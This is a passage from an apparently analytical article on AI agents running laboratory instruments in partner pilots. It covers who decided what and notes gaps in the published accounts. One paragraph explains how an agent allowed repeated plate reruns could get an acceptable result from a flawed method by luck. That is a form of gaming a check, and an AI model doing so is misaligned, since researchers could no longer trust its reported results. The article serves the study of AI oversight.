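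The agent acted within its authority, because the team had designed the workflow to let it adjust the range. But this design also let the agent decide whether a result was good enough, whether to use another plate, and whether to change the experiment. The published account doesn't explain how the team set the boundaries for these decisions. Campaign limits could state them, for instance by allowing two extra plates and a top concentration between 50 and 200.

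The number of reruns affects validity as well as cost. If a flawed method produces an acceptable curve 20% of the time by luck, an agent allowed to try five plates has a 67% chance of getting at least one. The agent should therefore keep the rejected results and record why it rejected them. Saturation was a sound reason for rejection here, but a poor fit alone might not be.

A doctoral student at the University of Washington gave his agent less freedom. It watched a qPCR run, which copies a piece of DNA by repeated heating and cooling, to judge when to stop. Anthropic writes in its summary that the agent "halts the procedure at the right moment". According to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, the agent first asks the researcher whether to stop or continue. If he says stop, it ends the reaction and has the instrument hold the sample at 4 °C, a sensible safe state for DNA.

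Asking the researcher works only if he answers in time. If each cycle takes 90 seconds and the reaction should stop within two cycles, he has three minutes to reply. The accounts don't say what the agent does if he is asleep. Stopping at 4 °C might be a better default than continuing, because he wouldn't have to wake up.

In a pilot by the automation company Tetsuwan Scientific, a camera detected bubbles in a reagent. In Anthropic's account, the agent found a centrifuge on the network and sent it commands. Tetsuwan's report, as the blog post describes it, adds that the system messaged an operator, who carried the sealed plate to the centrifuge and later brought it back. noze also mentions a message to people, but describes a tube rather than a plate.

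In this recovery, the system gave the operator instructions and kept control of the experiment, but it still needed some of the checks that a handover needs. If the operator put the plate back the wrong way round and the software recorded only that she had replied, every later sample could end up in the wrong well.

| Pilot | What the software decided | What people decided or did |
|---|---|---|
| QuEra, recovery | The program chose among fixed recoveries | Engineers set the task and the standard of proof |
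| QuEra, tuning | The agent chose settings | Engineers set the safety bounds |
| Genentech | The agent chose speeds and retries | Researchers explained the bubbles |
| Carnegie Mellon | The agent rejected a result and changed the concentration | The team delegated these choices beforehand |
| Washington | The agent chose when to ask | The researcher decided whether to stop |
| Tetsuwan | The system proposed a recovery | An operator carried the plate |

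The laboratories made most of these choices themselves, since MHS doesn't prescribe one arrangement. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) describes another interface, whose stricter default for laboratory use requires the experimenter to approve an agent's writes to an instrument before they go ahead.

### What the reports leave out

Anthropic and its partners supplied the results, and both have reasons to present them well. Anthropic wants laboratories to adopt the standard, and QuEra wants customers to trust its machines. Anthropic says it shared the standard with "a handful" of laboratories and manufacturers. It published selected early projects without saying how many attempts failed or how many projects the partners gave up, so the success rates can't be combined into an estimate of how agents would perform in an ordinary laboratory.

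News coverage adds little confirmation. *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026) also reports that people at Genentech had to intervene over the bubbles, but the information comes from Anthropic's announcement, so the article is not an independent source.

The accounts also differ on some details. QuEra says its specialists spent two to three weeks on the earlier recovery script, while Anthropic says several months. In another Tetsuwan experiment, which compared a model of pipetting precision with the manufacturer's specification, Tetsuwan counts 33 wins in 45 sessions and Anthropic counts 31. These differences don't affect safety, but even simple figures changed between the laboratory and the announcement.

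The reports of problems are probably more reliable than the reports of success, because the partners had little to gain from inventing problems. Tetsuwan, for example, found that about a third of the variation in its pipetting data came from evaporation at the edges of the plates. The machines had dispensed thousands of samples without indicating that the experiment was partly measuring evaporation.

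The partners also counted human help differently. QuEra credits one engineer with catching the agent "more than once" before it wasted effort on a wrong idea. Claude reportedly stopped for approval "often", but only some experiments stayed paused overnight, and no one reports how many. Genentech's explanation is reported as a limitation, and Anthropic's account omits the walk to Tetsuwan's centrifuge. None of these descriptions gives a rate of human help that another laboratory could use to plan staffing.

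A useful log would record every request for an approval, explanation or manual task, including unanswered ones, with the times of the request and any response. For Tetsuwan's recovery, these records would affect the staffing requirements in the envelope. The laboratory could be empty if the recovery was autonomous, but if someone had to carry the plate, a person had to be in the building, reading messages and able to reach the centrifuge before the reagent spoiled.
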